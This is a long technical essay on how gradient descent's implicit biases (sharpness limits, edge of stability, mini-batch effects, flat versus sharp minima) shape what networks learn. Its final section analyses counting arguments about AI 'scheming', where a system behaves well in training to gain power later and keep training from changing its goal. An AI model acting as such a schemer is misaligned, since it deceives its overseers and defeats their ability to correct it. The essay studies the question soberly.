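If nothing raises the sharpness again, self-stabilization can leave it far below 2/η. The loss gradient is zero at the minima of ½(xy − 1)², so α is zero too. The two equations then keep y² + βx²/2 nearly constant. A run that starts with a small oscillation and a sharpness 2.7 above the threshold should therefore end about 2.7 below it. For the run at η = 0.15, this predicts a final sharpness of 10.6, and the actual value was 9.8.

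Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, point out that sharpness often ends further below 2/η in matrix factorization than in neural networks. The gap can be small when the product has more factors. Kreisler, Nacson and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient Descent Monotonically Decreases the Sharpness of Gradient Flow Solutions*, trained a product of four weights to equal 1, and the sharpness ended just below 2/η.

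Kreisler and colleagues also found a quantity that falls steadily while the loss and the sharpness fluctuate. It is the sharpness of the minimum that gradient flow would reach from the current weights. For products of single numbers, they prove that gradient descent never increases this quantity, for a large range of starting points and learning rates. With two factors, this follows from the step formula. Gradient flow from (x, y) ends at a sharpness of √((x² − y²)² + 4), and each step of gradient descent shrinks the magnitude of x² − y² as long as η|r| is below √2. The quantity also fell steadily in experiments on larger networks, including a 20-layer ResNet. If training starts at a high learning rate and later switches to a very low one, the final sharpness is roughly the value of this quantity at the switch, so a longer first phase gives a flatter solution.

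The final sharpness also depends on the form of the loss. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Good regularity creates large learning rate implicit biases*, analyzed a family of losses that depend on xy. They found that the final sharpness is close to 2/η for losses that grow slowly away from their minima, and at most about 1/η for losses that grow steeply. In their neural network experiments, batch normalization, which rescales the activations within each layer, restored the edge of stability in cases where a steep loss had removed it.

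### Averaging out the oscillation

In many networks, several eigenvalues reach the threshold, and the oscillations in their directions interact, often chaotically. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, avoid this difficulty by describing only the average path of the weights. With one oscillating direction, x averages to zero but x² doesn't. If σ² is the average of x², the smoothed path follows

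dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S)

The solution of this equation is called a central flow. σ² must equal 2α/β, because only that value keeps the sharpness constant at 2/η. Substituting it removes exactly the part of the gradient that would raise the sharpness. When several directions oscillate, a covariance matrix replaces σ². Three conditions determine this matrix: no eigenvalue rises above 2/η, the weights oscillate only in directions whose eigenvalue is at 2/η, and no variance is negative.

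Cohen, Damian and colleagues tested the central flow on a Vision Transformer trained with η = 0.01. One eigenvalue reached the threshold at about step 2,900 and a second at about step 3,600. The central flow stayed close to the real weights throughout, while gradient flow moved increasingly far from them. The central flow also predicted the variance of the oscillation in each direction. The loss along the central flow never increases, so the short-term rises in the real training loss come from the oscillation.

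The derivation is informal, and the central flow becomes less accurate at high learning rates. Large spikes and higher-order effects can also cause errors, more often with cross-entropy than with squared error. Where the approximation holds, doubling the learning rate η makes the weights move twice as fast, but changes their path only by halving the highest sharpness they can reach.

### Mini-batch training

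Most practical training uses mini-batch SGD. Sharpness then tends to level off below 2/η, and smaller batches make it lower still. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, explain this by measuring curvature as each step encounters it. If g and H are the gradient and Hessian of the loss on one random batch, they define

Batch Sharpness = E[gᵀHg] / E[‖g‖²]

where E is the average over batches. In their experiments on two image datasets, Batch Sharpness rose to 2/η and hovered there for every batch size they tried.

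For example, suppose a model has one weight x and two training examples. The loss on one example is 10x², and the loss on the other doesn't depend on x. The average loss is 5x², so the ordinary sharpness is 10, and full-batch training is stable up to a learning rate of 0.2. With a batch size of one, half of the steps leave x unchanged and the other half multiply it by 1 − 20η, so training is stable only up to 0.1. Batch Sharpness is 20, which gives the correct limit of 2/20. At this limit, the ordinary sharpness is half of 2/η.

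Mini-batch training oscillates even without high curvature, because different batches have different gradients even at a minimum. To distinguish these oscillations from those caused by high curvature, Andreyev and Beneventano increased the learning rate or reduced the batch size partway through training. When they did this before Batch Sharpness had reached 2/η, the oscillations grew a little and settled again. When they did it afterward, training became unstable and the loss spiked.

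Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, calculated how far the ordinary sharpness falls below 2/η. Let σᵤ² be the variance of the batch gradient along the top eigenvector. Each step multiplies the average of x² by (1 + ηy)² and then adds η²σᵤ². For the sharpness to stay level, this average must equal 2α/β, as before. The added noise would push it higher unless 1 + ηy were below 1, so y must be negative. Solving for small y gives

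gap below 2/η = ηβσᵤ²/(4α)

The gap shrinks as the batch grows and disappears when every step uses the full training set. Liao and colleagues report that this formula matched the measured gaps in several types of network trained on CIFAR-10. The formula relies on the same assumption of a single unstable eigenvalue, and also assumes that the noise is small and that x and y are independent. According to *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026), mini-batch training with momentum also operates at a stability limit, which depends on the batch size.

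### Why norms and priors miss this bias

The runs from (4, 0.3) all have the same loss function, training data and starting weights. A rule that uses only these, even with a fixed norm or prior added, must predict the same endpoint at every learning rate. For example, choosing the smallest-norm solution with positive weights always gives (1, 1). But the endpoints range from (4.00, 0.25) to (1.12, 0.89). At these minima the sharpness happens to equal the squared Euclidean norm, so the learning rate limits the norm too, but gradient descent doesn't go on to minimize it.

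A Bayesian posterior also favors flat minima, but its preference grows gradually with flatness and does not depend on the learning rate η. Around a minimum with sharpness S, the strip where the loss is below a small ε is about 2√(2ε/S) wide. The strip is therefore about 35% as wide at (4, 0.25) as at (1, 1), so the stretch of the curve near (4, 0.25) has less posterior probability even if the prior favors neither point. The outcome of gradient descent, by contrast, changes abruptly with η. When started close enough to (4, 0.25), it settles there at a learning rate of 0.12 but moves away at 0.13.

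The learning rate alone doesn't determine the endpoint either, because 2/η is only an upper limit on the sharpness. From a start near (1, 1), gradient descent ends near (1, 1) at all three learning rates in the table. The limit is a better predictor of the final sharpness in neural networks, because progressive sharpening often raises the sharpness to 2/η.

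## Does the limit on sharpness change which function is learned?

The limit on sharpness changes the learned function in some models but not in others. It applies to weight settings, and settings with very different sharpness can compute the same function. For example, the minima of ½(xy − 1)² differ in sharpness but all give the same prediction. The learned function has to change only if the limit rules out every weight setting that computes it.

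The limit on sharpness changes which function is learned in ReLU networks with one input and one hidden layer, where a high learning rate forces the function to be smoother. This smoothness guarantee weakens quickly as the number of inputs grows. In diagonal linear networks, the learning rate can make the solution more or less sparse. But flatter solutions don't always generalize better.

### ReLU networks with one input

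A ReLU network with one input and one hidden layer computes a function made of straight pieces. Each hidden neuron, v·ReLU(wx + b), adds a kink where the slope changes by |vw|. Multiplying w and b by 10 and dividing v by 10 changes the sharpness but not the function. Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry therefore calculated, in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability* (2021), the lowest sharpness possible among all parameter settings that compute a given function.

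Let the loss be half the average squared error. At an interpolating solution, the sharpness is at least the squared length of the average gradient of the network's output, where the average is over the training inputs. The output bias contributes 1 to this squared length. A neuron that is active to the right of its kink at t contributes

w²P²D² + v²P²(1 + M²)

Here P is the fraction of training inputs to the right of t, M is their mean, and D = M − t is their average distance from the kink. A sum of two squares p² + q² is never less than 2|pq|, so the contribution is at least 2|vw|·P²D√(1 + M²). Rescaling the neuron doesn't change vw, so this bound holds for every version of the function:

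sharpness ≥ 1 + 2 Σ |slope change at t| · g(t)

The weight g(t) is P²D√(1 + M²), or the matching quantity for the inputs to the left of t if that is smaller. Gradient descent can settle only where the sharpness is at most 2/η, which gives

Σ |slope change at t| · g(t) ≤ 1/η − ½

The table shows the largest slope change the bound allows for a function with a single kink, given many training inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1.

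| Position of the kink | g | Largest slope change, η = 0.1 | Largest slope change, η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 68 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 0.020 | 486 | 77 |
| 0.9 | 0.00017 | 55,000 | 8,700 |

The bound is strictest near the center of the data, and it allows any slope change outside the range of the training inputs. It holds for any starting weights and any number of neurons, and also for mini-batch SGD, whose average path near a minimum follows that of gradient descent. The theorem assumes that no kink falls on a training input, though Mulayoff and colleagues prove a looser version without this assumption.

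They also tested the effect directly by tripling the learning rate in one run when gradient descent was already close to a minimum. The loss jumped, and training ended at a smoother function that fitted the same points. An otherwise identical run without the increase stayed at the original minimum, so the learning rate alone changed the function.

### Noisy labels

A function that fits noisy labels exactly has to turn sharply many times. Suppose the true function is zero, and the labels of n evenly spaced inputs are noise with standard deviation σ. Neighboring inputs are about 2/n apart, so an interpolating function has slopes of order σn and changes slope by about that much at about n places. The sizes of these changes add up to a total of order σn².

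Qiao, Zhang and colleagues prove in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (2024) that, with high probability, gradient descent can't settle at any solution that fits the data perfectly in this example unless the learning rate is at most of order 1/n². With a fixed learning rate and enough data, the limit on sharpness therefore excludes all such solutions, however wide the network is.

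The solutions that remain can still predict well. If a stable solution's training error is no higher than the true function's, its mean squared error away from the edges of the data falls like n^(−4/5), up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of training examples. Ten times as much data reduces the error about sixfold. This is close to the best possible rate for functions whose slope changes by a limited total amount, and no form of kernel ridge regression can match it in the worst case. Qiao and colleagues observed in experiments that gradient descent meets the condition on training error, but they don't prove it. If the learning rate is too high, the limit on sharpness can exclude good approximations to the true function, and the network underfits.

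### Diagonal linear networks

The same argument applies to a diagonal linear network, here in the form wᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. If mᵢ is the mean of the i-th input over the training set, the squared length of the average gradient is Σ(uᵢ² + vᵢ²)mᵢ², which is at least 2Σ|wᵢ|mᵢ². A stable solution must therefore satisfy

Σ |wᵢ|mᵢ² ≤ 1/η

The limit on sharpness also limits a weighted ℓ₁ norm, but only if the inputs have nonzero means. Nacson, Ravichandran and colleagues (2022) used stability to prove such a bound in *Implicit Bias of the Step Size in Linear Diagonal Neural Networks*. They showed that with non-centered data, a large learning rate can lead to sparse solutions even when the starting weights are so large that gradient flow would stay in the kernel regime.

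With centered data, a high learning rate can have the opposite effect. *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks* (Even, Pesme and colleagues, 2023) trained diagonal linear networks on 20 examples with 30 independent, normally distributed inputs, only three of which affected the label. Raising the learning rate lowered the test error of mini-batch SGD but raised that of full-batch gradient descent.

Their theorem helps explain the difference. If training converges to an interpolating solution, that solution approximately minimizes the same function as under gradient flow, but with a different effective starting value αᵢ for each weight:

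αᵢ² = α² · exp(−Σ q(ηgᵢ))

The sum runs over all training steps, gᵢ is the loss gradient with respect to wᵢ at each step, and q(x) is close to x² when x is small. When the effective starting values are tiny, the minimized function is roughly Σ ln(1/αᵢ)|wᵢ|. A weight with larger gradients therefore gets a smaller αᵢ and a heavier penalty.

Suppose the three relevant true weights all equal c, and training starts from w = 0. With full batches, the expected squared gradient at the first step is 1.2c² for a relevant weight and 0.15c² for an irrelevant one. With a batch size of one, the values are 5c² and 3c². Full-batch gradient descent thus puts the heaviest penalty on the weights it should keep, while SGD penalizes all weights more evenly, as the ordinary ℓ₁ norm does.

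Even and colleagues found the strongest effects at learning rates just below the point where training diverges. The effective starting values depend on the whole path of training, so this result doesn't provide a norm that can be fixed before training. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (2026) extends the analysis of gradient descent to networks of any depth, under bounds on the learning rate.

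### More inputs weaken the guarantee

*The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks* (Nacson, Mulayoff and colleagues, 2023) extends the smoothness bound to networks with several inputs. A kink is then a line, plane or hyperplane, and its weight g again depends on how many training inputs lie on each side. When the researchers trained a network to distinguish 512 images of the digits 0 and 1, higher learning rates led to smoother functions and better validation accuracy.

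They also showed that which functions are excluded depends on the architecture. One example is the pyramid-shaped function ReLU(1 − |x₁| − |x₂| − …) with two or more inputs, when the training inputs surround the pyramid. For any fixed learning rate, stable networks with one hidden layer can't approximate this function arbitrarily well, however many neurons they have, but a network with two hidden layers can represent it exactly at a stable minimum.

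The bound becomes much less useful as the number of inputs d grows. Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, studied data spread evenly through a ball of radius 1. For a neuron whose kink is at distance t from the center, g is roughly proportional to (1 − t)^(d+2). Halfway to the surface, this factor is 1/8 with one input but 1/4,096 with ten. As d grows, more of the data also lies near the surface, where the bound is weakest. The share more than 0.9 from the center rises from 10% with one input to 65% with ten.

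Liang and colleagues prove that the gap between training and test error still goes to zero for stable solutions as the number of examples n grows. But in the worst case, the gap can't shrink faster than n^(−2/(d+1)), where d is the number of inputs to the network. With ten inputs, reducing the gap tenfold can require about 300,000 times as much data. For networks trained with an explicit penalty on the Euclidean norm of the weights (weight decay), the gap shrinks roughly as n^(−1/4), so 10,000 times as much data is enough for any number of inputs.

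This worst case covers all stable solutions, including ones that gradient descent might never find. But in experiments, gradient descent found solutions with the same weakness. Liang and colleagues trained a network with 2,048 hidden neurons on 512 noisy examples of a linear function of ten inputs. At a learning rate of 0.9, each neuron was active on at most about 10% of the examples but kept large weights. The mean squared error was about 1.1, roughly the variance of the label noise. With weight decay and a learning rate of 0.01, all neurons stayed active and the error was 0.055.

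A neuron that is rarely active adds little to the average curvature, so the sharpness limit allows it to have large weights. A norm penalty counts those weights however rarely the neuron is active. The limit and the penalty can therefore lead to very different functions, even though both favor smoothness when the input is one-dimensional.

### Why the sharpness limit is not a preference for volume

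The sharpness limit need not favor the same solutions as a Bayesian posterior, even though flat minima tend to have more volume around them. The limit depends only on the largest curvature, while local volume depends on the curvature in every direction.

Take two minima of a loss with three weights. The first has curvatures of 10, 10 and 10, and the second has 30, 0.1 and 0.1. In a direction with curvature h, the weights can move a distance of √(2ε/h) before the loss rises by ε. The volume of the region where the loss rises by less than ε is therefore proportional to 1 divided by the square root of the product of the curvatures:

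| Curvatures | Product | Relative volume | Largest curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 1,000 | 1 | 10 |
| 30, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3 | 58 | 30 |

If the prior density is the same at both minima, a posterior sample is about 58 times more likely to land near the second. With a learning rate of 0.1, the limit on sharpness is 20, so gradient descent can settle at the first minimum but not at the second. With a learning rate of 0.05, both minima are stable, and the starting weights determine which one training reaches. The posterior odds are the same at both learning rates.

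Minima that satisfy the limit can also differ enormously in volume. With 1,000 weights, a minimum where every curvature is 5 has 2⁵⁰⁰ (about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰) times the local volume of one where every curvature is 10. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 can settle at either.

### Sharpness as a predictor of generalization

In 2017, Laurent Dinh and colleagues objected to explaining generalization by flatness, because rescaling the weights can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing the function. With the loss ½(xy − 1)², the minima at (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) have the same product xy, but their sharpness is 2 and about 10,000. Sharpness alone therefore can't show that a network generalizes badly. This objection doesn't apply to the bounds for ReLU networks, because they concern the flattest version of each function. They imply that a flat solution is smooth in the weighted sense,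 but not that a sharp solution is rough.

Rescaling also complicates results for deeper networks. *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* (Ma and Ying, 2021) shows that flat minima limit how steeply a network's output changes with its input. The first layer multiplies inputs by weights, so a small change in the input has the same effect as some small change in those weights. But the limit also depends on the norm of the first layer, and Nacson, Mulayoff and colleagues point out that this norm can be large.

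Researchers have also defined versions of sharpness that rescaling doesn't affect. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) found that even these are poor indicators of generalization in modern settings. The correlation was clearly positive in some narrow groups, such as ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 with a particular kind of data augmentation. It disappeared when they compared all their models together, and it was much weaker for vision transformers, even among models trained with the same augmentation. They advise against claiming even a correlation between flatter minima and better generalization.

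### Sharp minima from larger datasets

Some of the best solutions for a small dataset are sharp. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, trained networks on datasets of different sizes and compared them on the training loss of the smallest dataset. A network trained on all 60,000 MNIST images also fits any 60 of them, so training on those 60 could in principle find it. Their fully connected network reached 97.7% test accuracy when trained on the full set and 67.5% when trained on 60 images.

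Fan and colleagues estimated the volume around each network by moving its weights in 500 random directions and measuring how far they could go before the training loss exceeded 0.1. When they used the loss on the small dataset, the networks trained on little data had much more volume around them than the more accurate networks. They conclude that training on little data finds large, flat regions that generalize poorly, and that the better solutions are sharp and hard to find. Adding data shrinks the flat regions faster than the regions around the better solutions, until the latter are the largest left.

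Most sharp solutions still generalize poorly. When Fan and colleagues added wrongly labeled images to the training set, the resulting networks usually had even less volume around them and generalized worse. For a fixed dataset, smaller batches led to larger volumes and better accuracy, as did sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that explicitly seeks flat regions. Flatness may therefore help compare solutions that different optimizers find on the same data, even though it gives the wrong ranking when they come from datasets of different sizes.

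Fan and colleagues say their image results support the idea that training favors large volumes. But they measured the volume around individual networks, not the total volume that determines where a posterior sample lands. Estimates from random directions are also unreliable in high dimensions, though they argue that the differences between their image networks are large enough to outweigh the errors.

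The pattern did not always hold on modular arithmetic or on a simple task of classifying points on a spiral, where networks trained on enough data sometimes had less volume around them than networks trained on still larger datasets. In modular arithmetic, extending training from 500 to 5,000 epochs greatly increased test accuracy while the volume around the network shrank. In contrast, the study that compared grokking to glass formation found that solutions that generalize have more total volume. Both findings can be true if the solutions that generalize form many small regions.

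## Do these biases undercut counting arguments about the goals an AI learns?

The biases of gradient descent undercut the step in these arguments from the share of fitting solutions that have a property to the chance that training produces it. In logistic regression, for example, training reliably ends in a region that contains very little of the volume. But refuting an argument for one kind of goal doesn't show that training will produce another kind. Researchers disagree about which goals the biases of large-scale training favor, and results on small models don't settle the question.

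### Schemers and other systems that do well in training

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) uses "scheming" to mean behaving well in training in order to gain power later. A schemer must understand its training process and have a goal that extends beyond the current episode, which is roughly the period over which training rewards its actions. Good behavior now must also help it gain power later, for instance by stopping training from changing its goal.

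Suppose training rewards an AI system for collecting gold coins during an episode. Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of system that would score well:

- A training saint wants to collect gold coins during the episode.
- A misgeneralized system wants something that nearly always comes with gold coins.
- A reward seeker wants the reward itself.
- A schemer has some longer-term goal, which could be almost anything, and collects coins as a means to it.

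All four can behave identically throughout training, just as the weights (5, 0) and (0, 2.5) both fit the single example in the linear regression problem. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, therefore treats scheming, which he calls deceptive alignment, as a question about implicit bias. In his example, a network learns to separate blue objects of one shape from red objects of another. Either color or shape is enough to separate the training data, but when the colors are swapped, the network always classifies the objects by color.

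### Three versions of the counting argument

Carlsmith sets out what he calls the strict counting argument:

1. A non-schemer does well in training only if it has a fairly specific goal.
2. A schemer can do well with a very wide range of goals, provided that scheming is a good way to gain power.
3. So, among the systems that do well, there are more possible schemers than non-schemers.
4. So, other things equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

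Carlsmith has doubts about the last step, because its most natural reading treats training as a random draw in which every system is equally likely. He gives more weight to a hazy counting argument:

1. There seem to be many ways for a system to become a schemer and still do well in training.
2. So, without a strong reason to think that training avoids schemers, the possibility deserves substantial weight.

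Carlsmith calls this version "unprincipled and informal". After weighing other considerations as well, he puts the probability of scheming at about 25% if standard training methods produce a goal-directed system that understands its situation and is somewhat more capable than humans.

Hubinger gives a version in which the goal is one part of a larger program:

1. If training is demanding enough, every system that does well fully understands what its trainers want.
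2. These systems need about the same knowledge of the world and the same ability to plan, so they differ mainly in their goals.
3. An aligned system must encode the trainers' goal, or a reliable way of finding it out. A deceptive system can have any long-term goal, because it can work out what the trainers want while it runs.
4. So deceptive systems leave more of the program unspecified, and there are more of them.
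5. Training finds each kind of system roughly in proportion to how many there are.

Hubinger later explained that he meant to count parameter settings. He supports the last step with Mingard and colleagues' finding that SGD and posterior sampling often assign similar probabilities to a function, but he considers it only slightly more likely than not that training works this way. He makes a separate argument for the case where the outcome depends on the order in which a system learns things.

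### The same reasoning predicts overfitting

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) give a parallel argument with a false conclusion. A network that generalizes must compute a fairly specific function, while a network that overfits can do almost anything on new inputs. There are therefore more overfitting networks, so by this reasoning training should produce one.

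Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit the training set is 19,999 raised to the power of 99,999,008, which has about 430 million digits. A function picked at random from these would have less than a 1 in 10^184,000,000 chance of answering at least half of the other problems correctly, yet trained networks do generalize to new problems.

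Networks can represent the bad functions. As evidence, Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who added a term to the training loss that rewarded mistakes on held-out data. The resulting networks fitted the training set almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data. Their weights were usually close to those of networks that generalize.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when there is no known reason to favor any. They consider the principle unsound and think the hazy argument also depends on it.

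### Functions, programs and weights

In a reply to Belrose and Pope, Hubinger agrees that counting functions gives the wrong answer, but argues that counting programs gives the right one. In the addition example, a program that stores the 992 training answers needs about 14,200 bits for the answers alone. Suppose a program for addition needs 1,000 bits and works correctly whatever bits follow it. If we generate a long program by flipping a coin for each bit, the result is at least 2^13,000 times more likely to start with the addition program than with the one that stores the answers.

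Hubinger's calculation, applied to goals, can favor deception even if the simplest aligned goal takes fewer bits to specify than any deceptive goal. Suppose the aligned goal takes 50 bits, while a deceptive goal takes 20 bits to specify "pursue the following in the long term" and 40 more to specify what to pursue. Any particular deceptive goal is then about 1,000 times less likely than the aligned one. But any setting of the 40 bits gives some deceptive goal, so only the first 20 bits have to be right. Deceptive goals as a group are therefore about a billion (2³⁰) times more likely than the aligned goal.

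The conclusion depends on these numbers, which are only illustrative, and on the assumption that only one non-deceptive goal does well. A commenter points out that many non-deceptive goals might track the reward closely enough. With 1,000 such goals of 50 bits each, the ratio falls to about a million.

Counting weights also avoids the prediction that all networks overfit, because randomly sampled networks tend to compute simple functions and do much better than chance on new images. So the overfitting example refutes counting functions but not counting weights. Counting weights can still fail. In very wide matrix factorizations with weights of standard size, nearly all the weight settings that fit the measurements, by volume, give the wrong matrix, while gradient descent starting from small weights finds the right one.

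One of the essay's authors replied that the correct measure is the distribution that initializes the weights, and that using it isn't an appeal to indifference. Whether to call this a counting argument is mostly a question of terminology. The harder problem is that nobody has measured how much of this volume belongs to schemers. Hubinger himself writes that researchers don't understand the parameter space of neural networks well enough to count effectively. His calculation with bits concerns programs for an idealized computer, which the author who replied considers irrelevant to neural networks.

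### The choice of what to count

A forum post, *counting arguments in ai safety*, uses Bertrand's paradox to illustrate the general difficulty. Suppose we draw a chord at random across a circle and want the probability that it is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The answer depends on how we draw the chord, which "at random" does not specify. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord at right angles to the radius there, and 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle.

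The 2×2 matrix with observed entries 1, 1 and 0 had the same problem, since the typical size of its missing entry depended on whether we counted matrices or balanced weight settings.

A commenter on the post objects that friendly goals would make up a tiny share of possible goals under almost any reasonable way of counting. The author replies that this is itself a counting argument about ways of counting. The author suggests that only a vanishingly small share of the possible DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce one with legs. Yet evolution produces legs easily. The author still accepts counting as weak evidence, which matters less the more the way of counting differs from how training works.

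Belrose and Pope also question whether goals are suitable things to count. The strict argument is most natural if an AI system stores its goal in a separate place, and that goal could vary while everything else stays the same. Belrose and Pope instead expect training to produce habits that particular situations trigger, with "goal" as a convenient description of the resulting behavior. Carlsmith replies that explicit goals do explain some human behavior, such as buying a ticket to New York because one wants to go there. He agrees that scheming becomes a much stranger hypothesis if AI systems have goals only in a weak sense, but his estimate assumes that they are strongly goal-directed.

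### Separating volume from reach

Even a correct count leaves out how readily training reaches each kind of solution. Let V(S) be the prior volume of the weights that fit the training data and make the system a schemer, and let P(S) be the probability that training ends at such weights. Define V(N) and P(N) in the same way for non-schemers. Call P/V the reach of a set of solutions, meaning the probability of ending there per unit of volume. Then

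P(S)/P(N) = [V(S)/V(N)] × [reach of S / reach of N]

This is true by definition for any training method. Counting can at best determine the volume ratio. To infer the odds of scheming from that ratio, one also has to assume that the reach ratio is close to 1, as it would be if training drew samples from the posterior.

We can calculate or estimate the reach ratio for some of the models in earlier sections. The table compares the odds of an outcome by volume with its odds after training.

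| Model and outcome | Odds by volume | Odds after training | Reach ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, isotropic Gaussian start, any outcome | – | same as by volume | 1 |
| Logistic regression on the two-point data, direction between 21° and 22° | 1 to 89 | over 10 million to 1 | over 100 million |
| Mingard and colleagues, 20% random labels, functions that only one method found | 1 to 142 | 3 to 1 | about 440 |

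The logistic regression runs start from standard normal weights and follow gradient flow on the exponential loss until t = 1,000,000. By then, the weights in nearly all runs point at about 21.1°, although the directions that fit the data cover 90°. The figure for Mingard and colleagues is rough because the two samples determined which functions belong to the set. With clean labels, the two methods agreed much more closely. In the binary perceptron, algorithms find solutions whose share of the total goes to zero as the number of weights grows, so the ratio there has no upper limit. However, most of those algorithms don't use gradients.

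One of these cases is enough to refute the general inference from volume to probability. The cases don't show that the reach ratio for schemers is far from 1, or whether it is above or below 1.

Carlsmith makes a similar point with invented numbers. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for each non-schemer-like goal that does well. If each step of gradient descent can halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to cancel this advantage, and a large training run may have over a million steps. In the equation above, the volume ratio is 2¹⁰⁰ and the reach ratio could be 2⁻¹⁰⁰ or smaller.

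But a step narrows down the goals only if the gradient distinguishes between them. In linear regression, training doesn't change the part of the weights perpendicular to the inputs, however many steps it takes. If a schemer and a training saint behave identically on every training example, the loss on those examples doesn't distinguish between them either. For the 100 steps to help, something else must make schemers harder to reach or reduce their reward, such as the extra reasoning they do.

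### Carlsmith's defense of uncertainty

Carlsmith replies to Belrose and Pope that the hazy counting argument is a way to handle ignorance about the biases of training. Suppose Bob ate at a restaurant in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about Bob's tastes, Carlsmith thinks we should give a substantial probability to Chinese food. If we then learn that Bob recently played golf, even though the city has many more cinemas than golf courses, that probability shouldn't change much. Likewise, he says, the fact that networks don't overfit doesn't tell us much about scheming until someone identifies a bias of training that explains both.

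Leaving out the Indian restaurant, counting alone favors Chinese over Mexican by 10 to 1. If Bob is 50 times as likely to pick any given Mexican restaurant as any given Chinese one, the odds become 5 to 1 for Mexican. Suppose instead we think the reach ratio is equally likely to be 1/1,000, 1 or 1,000. The probability of Chinese food is then about 1%, 91% or 99.99%, which averages 64%. Not knowing Bob's tastes moves the estimate from 91% towards 50%, but Chinese food is still more likely.

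If the volume ratio were 2¹⁰⁰, the same uncertainty would hardly matter. The hazy argument therefore depends on how large the count is compared with the possible biases, and for schemers neither is known. Treating a bias towards schemers as no less likely than an equally large bias against them is also a form of indifference reasoning. Belrose and Pope reject such reasoning, while Carlsmith asks what they would use instead when there is little evidence.

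He accepts that good evidence about the actual biases would override the count. If we learned, for example, that Bob loves Mexican food and hates Chinese food, the number of restaurants would matter much less.

### Which goals the biases might favor

Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Their objection to counting arguments can't support such a low figure, because it only removes a reason for a high one. They would also need evidence that training is biased against producing schemers.

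Some biases of gradient descent may make scheming less likely. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do, whereas a schemer has to change its behavior drastically in response to subtle signs that it can escape. Deep networks have also been described as ensembles of shallower ones, which would have difficulty implementing the chains of reasoning that scheming requires. Carlsmith's question about arguments from generalization applies to the argument from smoothness too. A schemer pursues the same goal during and after training, so in one sense its behavior doesn't change. Whether it counts as smooth depends on whether we look at its actions or at the rule that produces them.

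Simplicity could favor either side. Hubinger argues that the simplest deceptive goal is shorter than the trainers' goal, and that its advantage grows as the trainers' goal becomes more complex. Carlsmith expects the advantage to be small because schemers and non-schemers both need detailed concepts of honesty, human values and reward. A schemer's goal can therefore be simpler only in how it points to a concept the model already has.

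"Simple" also has several meanings. On the 2×2 matrix with observed entries 1, 1 and 0, the completion with the smallest nuclear norm has the largest effective rank, so the simplest completion by one reasonable measure is the least simple by another. An argument that training tends toward simple goals needs a measure of simplicity that describes both the training method and the goals. The results on norms, rank and sharpness concern weights and functions, and nobody has shown how to apply them to goals.

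Carlsmith and Hubinger agree that a bias towards fast computation counts against schemers. A schemer has to work out that good behavior serves its long-term goal, while a training saint can act on its goal directly. Carlsmith guesses that this disadvantage in speed outweighs any advantage in simplicity, and suggests that trainers could increase it, for example by putting systems under more time pressure. But Hubinger points out that extra computation doesn't require a longer program, so a preference for short programs can favor different goals than a preference for fast ones.

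The order of learning might matter more than norms or prior volume. When matrix factorization starts from small weights, training fits the strongest component of the data first. If something similar happens with goals, a system might first learn whichever goal earns the most reward for the least change to its weights. In an easy case this could be the intended goal, but it could also be a proxy such as "go right" if that works nearly as well as "get the coin".

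In Hubinger's scenario, the system learns more about the world as training continues, including what its trainers want, but its goals are still imperfect stand-ins. Training could improve performance by refining the stand-ins one at a time, or by replacing them with a pointer to the system's concept of what the trainers want. Hubinger thinks it is easier to extend a stand-in into a long-term goal. The system would then have a reason to use everything it knows about its trainers' wishes, and its performance would improve at once. After that, the goal would no longer affect performance, so the gradient would not correct it.

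This story requires the system to understand its training before its goals are accurate. Carlsmith notes that until the system has that understanding, training penalizes any long-term goal that leads it to sacrifice immediate reward. Gradient descent also has to turn a non-schemer into a schemer through small changes, each of which may need to improve performance. After a system starts scheming, training might continue to alter its goal, which would make scheming a poor way to protect that goal.

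### From small models to large ones

The results on small models show that volume alone doesn't determine what training finds. This applies to large models too, because anyone who assumes a reach ratio close to 1 has to justify it for the training method in question. The direction and size of particular biases are much less likely to carry over to large models.

One reason is the starting point. The calculations above mostly start from random weights, while developers of large language models usually apply reinforcement learning to a model that has already learned to predict text. In a common method, training maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original model. The best solution gives an output y the probability

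π(y) ∝ π₀(y)·e^(r(y)/β)

where π₀ is the original model and r is the reward. Belrose and Pope point out that this has the form of Bayesian inference, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. If two outputs earn the same reward, their relative probability stays the same. An output that was 1,000 times more likely than another before reinforcement learning is still 1,000 times more likely afterwards.

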